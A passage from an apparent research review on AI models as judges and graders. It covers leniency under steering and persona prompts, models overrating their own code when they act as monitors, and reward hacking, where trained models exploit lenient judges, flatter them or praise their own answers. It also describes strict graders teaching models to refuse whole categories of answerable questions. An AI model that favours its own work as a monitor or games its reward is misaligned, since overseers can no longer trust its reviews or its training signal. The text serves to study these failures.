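Nobody had graded the simulated answers by hand, so the study measures changes in generosity, not grading errors. The unsteered gpt-oss-20b gave much lower grades than the other two models, and a more generous setting could have brought its grades closer to the correct ones.

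More importantly, steering differs from training because it adds the same vector whenever the model runs, whether the model is talking to a student or grading in private. Training can teach a model to praise essays only when their author is present, which a constant vector can't reproduce. These results therefore show what could happen to grades if praise training strengthened a general trait, but they don't show that it does.

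### Telling a judge to be lenient, strict or agreeable

A prompt can also give a judge a persona, and some judges hardly respond to it. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models on checking answers to mathematics, science and general questions, using system prompts that told them, for example, to be lenient or strict. The best judges' accuracy varied by no more than 0.55%, but the lenient prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about 10%, and the strict prompt lowered Phi-4-mini's by about 12%.

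The judges had the correct answer in front of them, so they had little room to be lenient. A lenient judge has much more room when grading an essay, as the difference between science and language arts in Wu and Henriksson's results suggests.

Strict instructions reduced grading accuracy far more in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, which tested models as graders of a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. The best setup was off by an average of 1.64 marks out of 35, compared with a difference of 2.61 between two human graders. But a short preamble telling models to be strict raised the average error of 14 out of 17 open models to at least 8 marks, and three of them stopped grading altogether.

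Two sentences telling the models to withhold credit caused the damage, and the stern tone did not. One of them, "never give partial credit", was enough on its own to make two of the three models stop grading. If training works similarly, the accurate and warm copy in the praise experiment should grade much like the neutral one, and inflated verdicts should cause most of the harm. Training may work differently, though, because the model has to infer a rule from examples instead of reading it in a prompt.

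Less agreeable judges can be more accurate. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate the relevance of documents to web searches from 0 to 3 while playing characters high or low in five personality traits. Low agreeableness most consistently brought the models' ratings closer to human ratings. With DeepSeek-V3, for example, it raised Cohen's kappa on one collection to 0.308, from 0.275 without a personality.

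This could be because the default judges were a little too generous and a disagreeable character corrected them, but kappa measures agreement without showing whether the ratings were too high or too low. Chen and colleagues think a critical attitude may help a model tell degrees of relevance apart, which would improve its ratings even if it had not been too generous on average.

More agreeable characters also agreed with users more often in nine of the 13 small models tested in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026). Each model played 275 characters and responded to users' opinions. The correlation between agreeableness and agreement with users was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B but −0.48 in gpt-oss-20b, even though gpt-oss-20b was the model whose grades rose most when Wu and Henriksson steered it.

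Playing most characters made the models less sycophantic. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 for agreement as an ordinary assistant and 0.05 on average when it played a character. Like the steering results in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, this suggests that the role of grader might offset some of a model's flattery, though Shah and colleagues measured only agreement with opinions.

### Reducing deference without reducing praise

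Researchers can also start by weakening one kind of sycophancy and then check whether others weaken with it. Shapira and colleagues did this when they deleted weights that supported deference to users' wrong answers, and the models' comments on people's work became no less positive overall. The results for each kind of work are uneven:

| Share of comments judged positive | Llama, original | Llama, after deletion | Qwen, original | Qwen, after deletion |
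|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical solutions | 47.3% | 56.8% | 33.8% | 43.2% |
| Arguments | 54.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 68.2% |
| Poems | 46.4% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 32.1% |

Comments on mathematics became more positive in both models, and comments on poems became less positive. These differences may mean very little. Deleting the same number of weights at random raised Llama's average by 5.1 points and Qwen's by 3.7, while the targeted deletion changed Qwen's average by about the same amount and Llama's by less.

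Steering against deference also gave mixed results. It lowered the average positivity of Llama's comments from 49.4% to 45.7% but raised Qwen's from 42.2% to 49.8%.

When Shapira and colleagues weakened deference, praise did not consistently drop. This makes it less likely that praise training would change everything a model does, including its grades. The evidence is indirect, though, because a direct test of the transfer claim would strengthen praise and measure grades. A model's comments can also become more positive because it has become worse at finding mistakes in mathematics.

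### Verdicts before and after assistant training

AlDahoul and Zaki provide the best evidence that ordinary assistant training can change verdicts on a task that rarely appears in the training data. They asked models whether claims in social media posts were true, and varied the poster's job. For example, the same claim about slot machines might come from a line cook in one version and an accountant in another.

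Before assistant training, OLMo 2 32B was slightly more likely to accept claims from people in lower-status jobs than from people in higher-status jobs, but after training it was slightly less likely to. The reversal appeared at the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage, and the researchers confirmed it on 400 new claims using predictions they had fixed in advance. The model recognised the jobs equally well before and after training, so training had changed what it inferred from them.

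The effect depended on the training recipe. Tülu 3 70B and Meta's own assistant both started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B, but only Tülu 3 came to doubt people in lower-status jobs more. Alibaba's and Mistral's recipes did not produce the effect either. If praise training also changes grading, it might do so under only some recipes, and a transfer ratio measured on one model would be a poor guide to the ratio for another.

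The change was also very small, moving the probability of a "false" verdict by less than one percentage point. At every stage, the job changed the verdict for only about 2% of paired posts. A shift of that size would rarely matter in an essay grader.

Assistant training changed whom the models believed, but not how generous they were overall. All the models became better at separating true claims from false ones, so the training did not simply make them more willing to accept what they read.

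AlDahoul and Zaki searched the 866,138 conversations in the SFT data for the cause. They found almost no claims attributed to someone with a named job, and no single source of data that paired lower-status jobs with doubtful replies. They conclude that the cause is probably spread thinly across the data, and that the decisive test would be to repeat SFT with and without the suspected examples, which they have not done.

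## Checking a model that reviews its own work

A coding assistant can write a program, review it and approve it before anyone else reads it. The assistant might give the program 8 out of 10 when experts give it 5. A model can overrate its own work for at least four reasons, and training on inflated praise would directly explain only one of them, general leniency. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that training to flatter users caused the high score.

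### Four causes of a high self-score

A generally lenient model overrates everybody's work, including its own.

A model may also score its own programs higher because they are written in a familiar style, with the layout, variable names and comments it tends to produce. Another model's program in the same style would benefit just as much.

Once a model has presented a program as the solution, its commitment to that answer may lead it to keep treating the program as correct, even though it would find the bug if someone showed it the same code in a new conversation.

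Finally, a model can miss errors in review because it lacks the same knowledge it needed to avoid them, so the mistakes left in its work are the ones it is worst at finding. For example, if it doesn't know that a library function fails on an empty list, it will write the bug and then miss it in review.

### A test that separates them

Suppose a researcher has a model write programs for several hundred tasks and keeps those that deserve a 5, based on expert review and test suites. The researcher then collects programs by other models that also deserve a 5 and separates those with the same faults as the first model's programs from those with faults it avoided. The first model scores all the programs with the same grading prompt. It sees its own programs in four settings: in the conversation where it wrote them, and in fresh conversations where they are unlabeled, labeled as its own, or labeled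 as another model's.

The scores below are invented:

| Program | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's, different faults | Fresh conversation, no label | 5.6 |
| Another model's, same faults | Fresh conversation, no label | 6.4 |
| The reviewer's own | Fresh conversation, no label | 6.7 |
| The reviewer's own | Fresh conversation, labelled as another model's | 6.6 |
| The reviewer's own | Fresh conversation, labelled as its own | 6.8 |
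| The reviewer's own | Same conversation | 7.9 |

The model gives its own programs 2.9 points too many in the conversation where it wrote them. Each cause accounts for a part of this:

- General leniency adds 0.6, the amount by which the model overrates other models' programs with faults that it knows how to avoid (5.6 − 5.0).
- Blindness adds 0.8, because the score rises when another model's program contains the reviewer's own mistakes (6.4 − 5.6).
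- Familiar style adds 0.3, the remaining advantage of its own programs over others with the same faults (6.7 − 6.4).
- Commitment adds 1.2, the difference between the same conversation and a fresh one (7.9 − 6.7).

A label telling the model that it wrote the program raises the score by only 0.1, so knowing who wrote it can't explain much of the 1.2-point difference. If the label had raised the score to 7.9 as well, the cause would be the model's belief about who wrote the program, and moving the review to a fresh conversation would help only if nobody mentioned the author.

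Flattery in training could directly explain at most 0.6 of the 2.9 points.

Matching faults is feasible for code but harder for essays. Without matching, a researcher will get a single figure that combines the effects of style and blindness (1.1 here). Rewriting the model's own work in a neutral style, without changing its content, would help to separate the two effects. The prompt in the fresh conversations should make clear that the user is not the author. Otherwise, a sycophantic model might give the work a higher score, which would make commitment look weaker than it is.

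A model that scores its own work higher than another reviewer does may be lenient towards all work, so it helps to compare the two reviewers' scores for other work too. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents wrote research papers and reviewed one another's. Kimi Code gave its own papers an average of 5.0, while Claude Code gave them 3.2, a gap of 1.8 points. Kimi Code also scored the third agent Codex's papers 1.7 points higher than Claude Code did, so only 0.1 points of the gap could reflect special treatment of its own work.

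### Reviewing code in the conversation that produced it

The clearest evidence of commitment comes from Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. For the correctness test, they selected issues that a weaker model had failed to solve in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software problems. Each model wrote a patch (a change to the code), and the benchmark's tests determined whether it worked.

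The models then rated the patches' correctness on a ten-point scale. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message in a fresh conversation. In the second setting, it appeared in an earlier assistant turn. In the third, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, it scored the working patch above the failing one in about 99% of pairs (an AUROC of 0.99). This fell to about 92% when the patch was in an earlier assistant turn, and to about 89% when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same response.

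The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones, which is especially harmful in a reviewer meant to catch failures. Raising every rating by the same amount would have left the AUROC unchanged.

Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99, even when they were presented as its own earlier output. Across the models, correctness ratings rose mainly when a model rated a patch it had actually written. A developer who tests a self-reviewer on code it didn't write could therefore miss most of the problem.

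One reader of *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, a LessWrong forum post about the study, wondered in the comments whether the effect came from the rated content appearing twice in the conversation. The comparison between models makes this less likely, because repetition should also have raised ratings of other models' patches. The comparison doesn't show which cues lead a model to treat its own patch differently.

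Khullar and colleagues also had models rate the options in multiple-choice questions, choose one, and rate them all again. The models tended to raise their rating of the option they had chosen, though the effects were weaker and less consistent for question answering than for code. The researchers found similar shifts when models assessed the safety of their own actions.

The evidence on code comes from models that each wrote a single patch, whereas a working assistant may revise a program over dozens of turns. A baseline of 0.99 is also surprisingly high for judging code without running it, so many of the failing patches may have been easy to spot. The effect could be larger or smaller on subtler bugs.

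Commitment also doesn't seem to affect every kind of self-review. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether a model accepts fixes to its own draft as readily as a fresh model does, using fixes that a program had verified against the instructions. The four models tested showed little or no preference for keeping their own drafts. Accepting a specific correction may be easier than finding a fault unaided.

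### Confidence in an answer from the assistant's turn

Where an answer appears in a conversation can affect how a model judges it, even when the model didn't write it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They inserted each of the four answer choices in turn, either as the assistant's reply or as part of the user's message, and measured how confident the model was that the answer was correct.

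The study measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to the word "true", a percentage it stated, and a choice from seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Average confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn by 15.8, 18.1 and 26.8 percentage points, respectively. The increase varied widely between models, and on the seven-phrase scale it was 46.1 points for Qwen3 30B and 2.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, the increases on these three measures were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

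Because only one of the four answers is right, a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the answers came from the user, and from 198% to 315% when they appeared as the assistant's own. The models were overconfident in both cases, and placing the answer in the assistant's turn made them more so.

The wording of the prompts also changed slightly. With the percentage method, for example, the question used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so part of the effect may come from telling the model that the answer was its own.

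Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly trusts its own process and assumes it had a reason for any answer it gave. They also point out that sycophancy should have made the models more confident in the user's answers instead. This is some evidence that overrating one's own answers and deferring to users are different problems. But the prompt presented the user's answer without saying that the user believed it, so a sycophantic model had little to defer to.

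It is unclear why placement alone had such a large effect here but little effect when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code. One possible explanation is that an answer such as "B" doesn't show who wrote it, while a long patch may contain enough signs of another author that the model doesn't treat it as its own.

### What a label adds

Khullar and colleagues found that simply telling a model it had written a patch did not produce the bias. They showed models identical insecure patches in a fresh conversation and said that the model itself had written them, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by at most half a point on the ten-point scale across these conditions. The ratings shifted much more when the model's own patch was placed in its earlier turn. The models were rating security risk, so the result may not apply exactly to ratings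 of correctness.

Newer evidence seems to contradict this. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose 20 story elements from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. No model wrote any of the sentences, so a judge could not favour its own prose.

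The researchers labelled each selection as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Identical selections scored 0.43 points higher on average when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, and all ten judges shifted in that direction. The true source of the selection had no detectable effect.

Testing whether a model favours its own work requires an unlabelled baseline. Compared with that baseline, Claude Opus 4.7 scored the selection 0.28 points higher when it was labelled as its own, and hardly changed its scores when it was labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 gave almost the same scores under the "own" label but scored 0.34 points lower under the other one. Comparing only the two labels would show a gap for both models, although only Claude was lenient toward work labelled as its own.

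The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test on research proposals, the labels shifted overall scores by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the "own" label slightly lowered scores for feasibility. A label probably has a small effect that depends on the task, and the conversation in which a model wrote the work can have a much larger effect.

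### When a model's own work really is better

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model scoring its own output higher than others' when human annotators consider them equally good. Without that condition, a strong model that correctly picked its own better answers would look biased.

Suppose a judge repeatedly chooses between its own response and a rival's. Let *A* be the share of cases in which its own response really is better, *L* the probability that it votes for itself in those cases, and *U* the probability that it votes for itself when its response is worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the difference between the votes that the judge gives itself and the votes that it deserves as:

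*bias = (1 − A) · U − A · (1 − L)*

The first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own response although it is worse, and the second is the share in which it rejects its own response although it is better. The two can cancel out, so *U* is the more important number to check for self-review. With invented values of *A* = 0.8, *L* = 0.9 and *U* = 0.5, the bias is 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02. This judge picks its own response 82% of the time, and that response is better 80% of the time. It looks almost fair, yet it picks its own response in half of the cases where that response is worse.

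But a high *U* doesn't prove favouritism either, because a judge may be unable to tell that the response is worse. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's inferior response with another model's inferior response to the same question. Write *s* for the probability that the judge votes for the first response over the rival's. The excess due to its own authorship is then:

*Δ = s(own response, rival) − s(other model's response, rival)*

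They applied the correction to four earlier experiments, covering 37,448 comparisons, and concluded that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. Individual results varied a great deal:

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse response | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
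| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 33.9% | −5.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| GPT-4 | CNN news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

GPT-4 chose its own inferior news summaries about half the time, but it was even more likely to choose other models' inferior summaries. At least on this measure, it judged summaries poorly but didn't favor its own.

This is the best available evidence for blindness as a cause of high self-scores. Judges often voted for wrong answers to questions that they had got wrong themselves, whether the answers were their own or another model's. Their uncertainty was also similar in both cases. However, the average of 10.4% is little reassurance about any particular model, because large excesses like Llama's remain on some tasks. Most of the models are also old. Even if a model has no bias in its own favour, blindness makes it a poor reviewer of its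 own work.

Chae and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about newer models. Before they added any labels, seven of their ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. After these changes, the judges favored their own selections by an average of 0.003 points.

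### Style and self-recognition

Chae and colleagues used a task that left no room for writing style, so their result can't rule out a preference for familiar prose. It might even mean that self-preference disappears when style plays no part.

Perplexity is one measure of familiarity, and it is low when a text is predictable to a model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted outputs by their perplexity for each judge. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, a judge should treat its own outputs and equally predictable outputs by others alike. Among the most predictable outputs, however, the measure of self-preference, which would be 1 if there were none, was still 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions. Self-preference on the programming tasks was stronger, at 1.88, for outputs that the judge identified as its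 own.

A model may identify its own code by style alone, though. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and four smaller or open models could pick out their own Python programs, and attributed their apparent self-recognition to surface cues. Claude Haiku showed the only clear self-preference in the study, and it disappeared under further testing.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), however, every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did, even after the researchers adjusted for the order of the answers and each judge's overall leniency. A Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

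Comparing each judge with a panel deals well with the objection that a judge's preference for its own answers is deserved, because the judge and the panel rank the same answer. But the comparison doesn't distinguish a preference for the judge's own style from an inability to see its own mistakes. Other models may spot a mistake in Qwen's answer that Qwen can't, and Qwen would then rank the answer too high even if it had no preference for its own style.

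### Whether flattery in training causes any of this

No published study appears to have tested whether flattery in training makes a model more lenient toward its own work. In the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues ran on successive checkpoints, the models didn't review their own output. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, list sycophancy and a model's overconfidence in its own answers as problems that can arise after pretraining. They report no experiment of their own and don't claim that one problem causes the other.

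Assistant training seems to make models more confident in their answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared pretrained models with the assistants made from them and found that training widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU by 13.1 percentage points, and using the chat format added another 2.7. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that post-training changes how firmly a model holds an answer far more than it changes how much a user's claim can sway the model. A model could therefore become more committed to its own answers during training without learning anything from inflated praise.

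A researcher could find out by giving the self-review test to the four copies in the praise experiment. If praise training transfers to grading, the copy trained on inflated praise should score both its own programs and other models' programs higher than the accurate and warm copy does. If the two copies differ only when they review programs in the conversation where they wrote them, praise training has instead strengthened the model's commitment to its own work, and a test on others' work would miss that effect.

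## What happens when a lenient model supplies the reward

The damage that a lenient judge does in training depends on how the developer uses its scores and on which responses it overrates most.

### Scores compared within a group

Several of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several responses to one prompt and learns from how they compare. Each response with reward *r* gets an advantage *A*:

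*A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation*

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes four essays that deserve 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. The essay that deserves 4 is polished, but its argument is flawed. The table shows how four invented judges would score the essays:

| Judge | Scores | Mean signed error | Advantages |
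|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Adds 2 to every score | 4, 6, 8, 10 | +2.00 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Adds 4, up to a maximum of 10 | 6, 8, 10, 10 | +3.50 | −1.51, −0.30, +0.90, +0.90 |
| Overrates only the polished essay | 2, 9, 6, 8 | +1.25 | −1.59, +1.03, −0.09, +0.65 |

Adding 2 to every score changes neither the advantages nor the choice between any two essays. Adding 4 raises the two best essays to the maximum score, so training no longer favours the better one. This gets worse as the model improves, because more of its essays reach the maximum. If all four essays score 10, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

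The judge in the last row scores three of the four essays correctly and has the smallest mean signed error of the three lenient judges, but it does the most damage. The flawed essay gets the largest advantage, and training pushes the model slightly away from the essay that deserves 6. Mean signed error is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a judge will do when it supplies the reward.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that language-model judges of code give too much credit for clean structure, conventional names and descriptive comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the program runs. In one case, the judge gave a codebase 4 out of 5 and a human expert gave it 2.

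Crowded scores also amplify noise. If a judge gives four equally good essays 8, 8, 8 and 9, the extra point is noise, but dividing by the small standard deviation gives the last essay an advantage of +1.73, more than the best essay earned from the accurate judge.

Under GRPO, praise training would do more harm if it lowered a judge's standard for good work than if it strengthened a general trait that raised every score equally.

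The order in which a judge sees two options can also bias its choice. In *Reels-RSI* (2026), a system repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for making explanatory videos, and a judge compared the new videos with the old. The judge chose the new video in all 48 comparisons where the new video came second, but in only 14 of the 24 where it came first. On an absolute scale from 20 to 100, the new videos scored only 0.8 points higher.

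### Rubrics and selective leniency

For open-ended work, developers often have a judge check each response against a rubric. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, calculate the score from pass or fail verdicts:

*score = Σ w(k) · v(k) / Σ max(w(k), 0)*

Here *w(k)* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *v(k)* is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Critical, major and minor criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 1.

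When a lenient judge passes every response on a criterion, that criterion no longer separates good responses from bad ones. A rubric for business plans might ask for a sound revenue forecast (weight 5), a list of competitors (3) and clear headings (1). A plan with a sound forecast and nothing else deserves 5/9, or 0.56. A plan with a plausible but faulty forecast that meets the other two criteria deserves 4/9, or 0.44. A judge that accepts any plausible forecast gives the second plan a perfect score and leaves the first at 0.56. Both plans now pass the most important criterion, so the two easy ones decide which plan scores higher.

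*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates failures of the judge from faults in the rubric. The researchers trained models against one judge and evaluated them with three frontier models from different families. Stronger training judges were much harder to exploit, but they could still be exploited. When the rubric left out important faults, judges that used it preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

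*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* describes a case like this, which it credits to Mahmoud and colleagues. The judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to criteria about whether a response mentioned something. After training, responses met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%, as the model wrote longer answers with more claims. It did worse on criteria about things to avoid. A judge that applied every criterion correctly could have rewarded the same behaviour, so inflated reward doesn't always come from a lenient judge.

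A trained model may also learn to flatter the judge or praise its own answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy and self-praise among the known exploits of rubric rewards. It also introduces a testbed in which researchers can give a judge a chosen bias and observe how that bias affects the trained model. Leniency towards polished work would be a natural bias to test.

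### Filtering and abstention

Uniform leniency matters whenever a score has to pass a fixed threshold. One common example is filtering, where the developer fine-tunes a model on the responses that the judge accepts.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 responses are good. A judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 accepts 384 good responses and 450 bad ones, so only 46% of the accepted responses are good, hardly better than the 40% in the unfiltered set. With the same TPR and a TNR of 0.75, the judge accepts only 150 bad responses, and 72% of the accepted responses are good.

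A lenient judge can also teach a model to guess. Imagine a reward of 1 for an answer that the judge accepts, 0 for one that it rejects, and 0.5 for "I don't know". If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, its expected reward is

*p · TPR + (1 − p) · (1 − TNR)*

A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.30 from an accurate grader, so the model does better by saying "I don't know". The same guess earns 0.30 × 0.96 + 0.70 × 0.75, or about 0.81, from the judge with a TNR of 0.25. Even an answer that is certainly wrong earns 0.75 on average from that judge, so the model never has a reason to abstain. If the TNR were 0.75, the guess would earn about 0.46 and abstaining would again be slightly better.

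GRPO's comparison within groups does not solve this problem, because the judge inflates the reward for answers relative to the fixed reward for "I don't know".

### What students inherit from a judge

Yue and Vance used this reward in 814 training runs. The models they trained, which they call students, were Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each run, a student was trained on 750 short factual questions from one of three public collections, with eight sampled answers per question, and then answered about 750 new ones. A penalty limited how far the student moved from the original model.

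The graders included an answer key, five open models of about the students' size, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and one of the open models with the correct answer in its prompt. The researchers also built graders with errors they placed by hand. They measured true reward, the same reward recalculated from checked answers and scaled from 0 to 100.

With its cut-off at 0.5, the Qwen3.5 9B judge accepted 33% of the Qwen student's wrong answers and 49% of Llama's on PopQA, one of the collections. It also rejected 10% and 13% of their right answers. By the formula above, answering pays on average once the chance of being right exceeds about 30% for Qwen and 3% for Llama, when the threshold should be 50%. The students behaved accordingly on new questions:

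| Student | Source of reward | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Answer key | 52% | 10% | 38% | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Lenient judge | 62% | 31% | 7% | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer key | 79% | 11% | 10% | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lenient judge | 81% | 18% | 1% | 81.7 |

Before training, the students' true rewards were 65.3 and 80.7, so training with the lenient judge had almost no benefit. Raising the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85 helped only partly. The Qwen student still abstained about half as often as a student trained with the answer key and the same higher reward, and it gave twice as many wrong answers.

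The particular mistakes that a judge rewarded mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. As a control, the researchers built a grader that rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula that no student could work out. After training, it accepted more than 80% of its students' wrong answers to the training questions and 35–36% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

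Habits of form, such as answer length, spread much further. When a grader usually rewarded wrong answers of five words or more, students wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs, and about two-thirds of the effect carried over. Students were also more willing to answer new questions of the kinds where their own judge would reward a wrong answer. This suggests that one undeserved 9 from a lenient essay judge would do little harm outside its own prompt, but that consistently overrating polished writing could affect everything the model writes.

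Students gained hardly any knowledge from an accurate grader. Yue and Vance compared each student with its untrained version, which answered every question 32 times and abstained where its answers agreed least, at the same overall rate as the student. Students trained with the answer key did 0.8 points worse than this baseline. Those trained with Sonnet did 0.3 points better, and those trained with the judge that had the correct answers did 1.0 point better, but neither gain was clearly different from zero.

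Strict judges caused harm too. With its cut-off set to accept only 35% of the untrained student's answers, the Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that Llama gave during training about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama was then tested on questions it had not seen in training. It replied "I don't know" to 98% of the former-state questions that it could answer before training, but still answered almost all of those about present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital 94% of the time.

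Strictness alone did not account for this. When a grader rejected right answers at random, often enough that its students abstained as much as the judges' students did, Llama refused 50% of the former-state capitals and Qwen refused 19%. To isolate the cause, the researchers used a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key, and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when the grader accepted all 12 and 90% when it rejected them. A judge can therefore accept a suitable number of answers overall and still teach a model to refuse a whole category of questions.

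The usual totals would not have revealed the problem, because strict judges mostly shifted refusals between kinds of question. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it either, because the judges doubted the same answers. Students rewarded for matching the answer they gave most often before training refused only 9–11% of the questions about capitals and earned about as much true reward as students trained with the answer key.

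These results cover only short factual answers and student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A preliminary test on open-ended requests found no category that the judges especially doubted, so the researchers trained no models on that task. How the results apply to essays is unknown.

### Students that exploit a fixed judge

A judge can accept more and more bad work during training without becoming more lenient, because the student may learn which wrong answers the judge accepts and write more of them.

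Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to solve school mathematics problems against judges whose weights never changed. A judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution was right. Wang set each judge's cut-off so that its TPR was 0.80 at the start. The table shows results for a student with 0.5 billion parameters. Accuracy and acceptance are for test problems before training and after 150 steps, while the TNR is for answers written before training and during steps 101–150:

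| Judge | Student's accuracy | Answers the judge accepts | Judge's TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 0.57 → 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 0.55 → 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.74 → 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.84 → 0.53 |

A developer who measured the TNR only before training would have badly overestimated how well these judges would perform. Wang used GRPO, which offered no protection because the judges overrated particular wrong answers, as in the last row of the essay example. The exploits were ordinary mistakes in fluent prose. One solution correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted it.

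Judges that better separated right from wrong answers at the start were generally exploited less. Across 12 combinations of judge and student, the rank correlation between this initial ability and the final depth of exploitation was −0.69. Judge size did not reliably predict exploitation across developers, since OLMo 2 7B ended up accepting 89% of its student's wrong answers.

Wang also trained with the true answers as the reward. This raised the accuracy of a larger student, with 1.5 billion parameters, by 5.4 percentage points. The smaller student showed no clear gain even with this reward, so its failure to improve under a judge may have had another cause. The steep falls under the weaker judges are harder to explain that way.

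Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same pattern when a model graded itself. Qwen3 4B wrote four answers to each mathematics problem, judged them without seeing the correct answer, and was trained with DPO to prefer those it had accepted. After two rounds, its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead used the correct answers to choose the training pairs, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy hardly changed.

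Here the judge might have changed as well, because it shared weights with the student. Two kinds of saved material, the judge from before training and the wrong answers from before training, are enough to separate growing leniency from exploitation. The acceptance rates below are invented:

| | Wrong answers from before training | Wrong answers from after training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from before training | 50% | 80% |
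| Judge from after training | 60% | 88% |

The old judge's acceptance rate is 30 percentage points higher for the new wrong answers than for the old ones. Its weights are the same in both cases, so the increase must be exploitation. The new judge accepts the old wrong answers at a rate 10 points higher than the old judge did, which must be growing leniency because the answers are the same.

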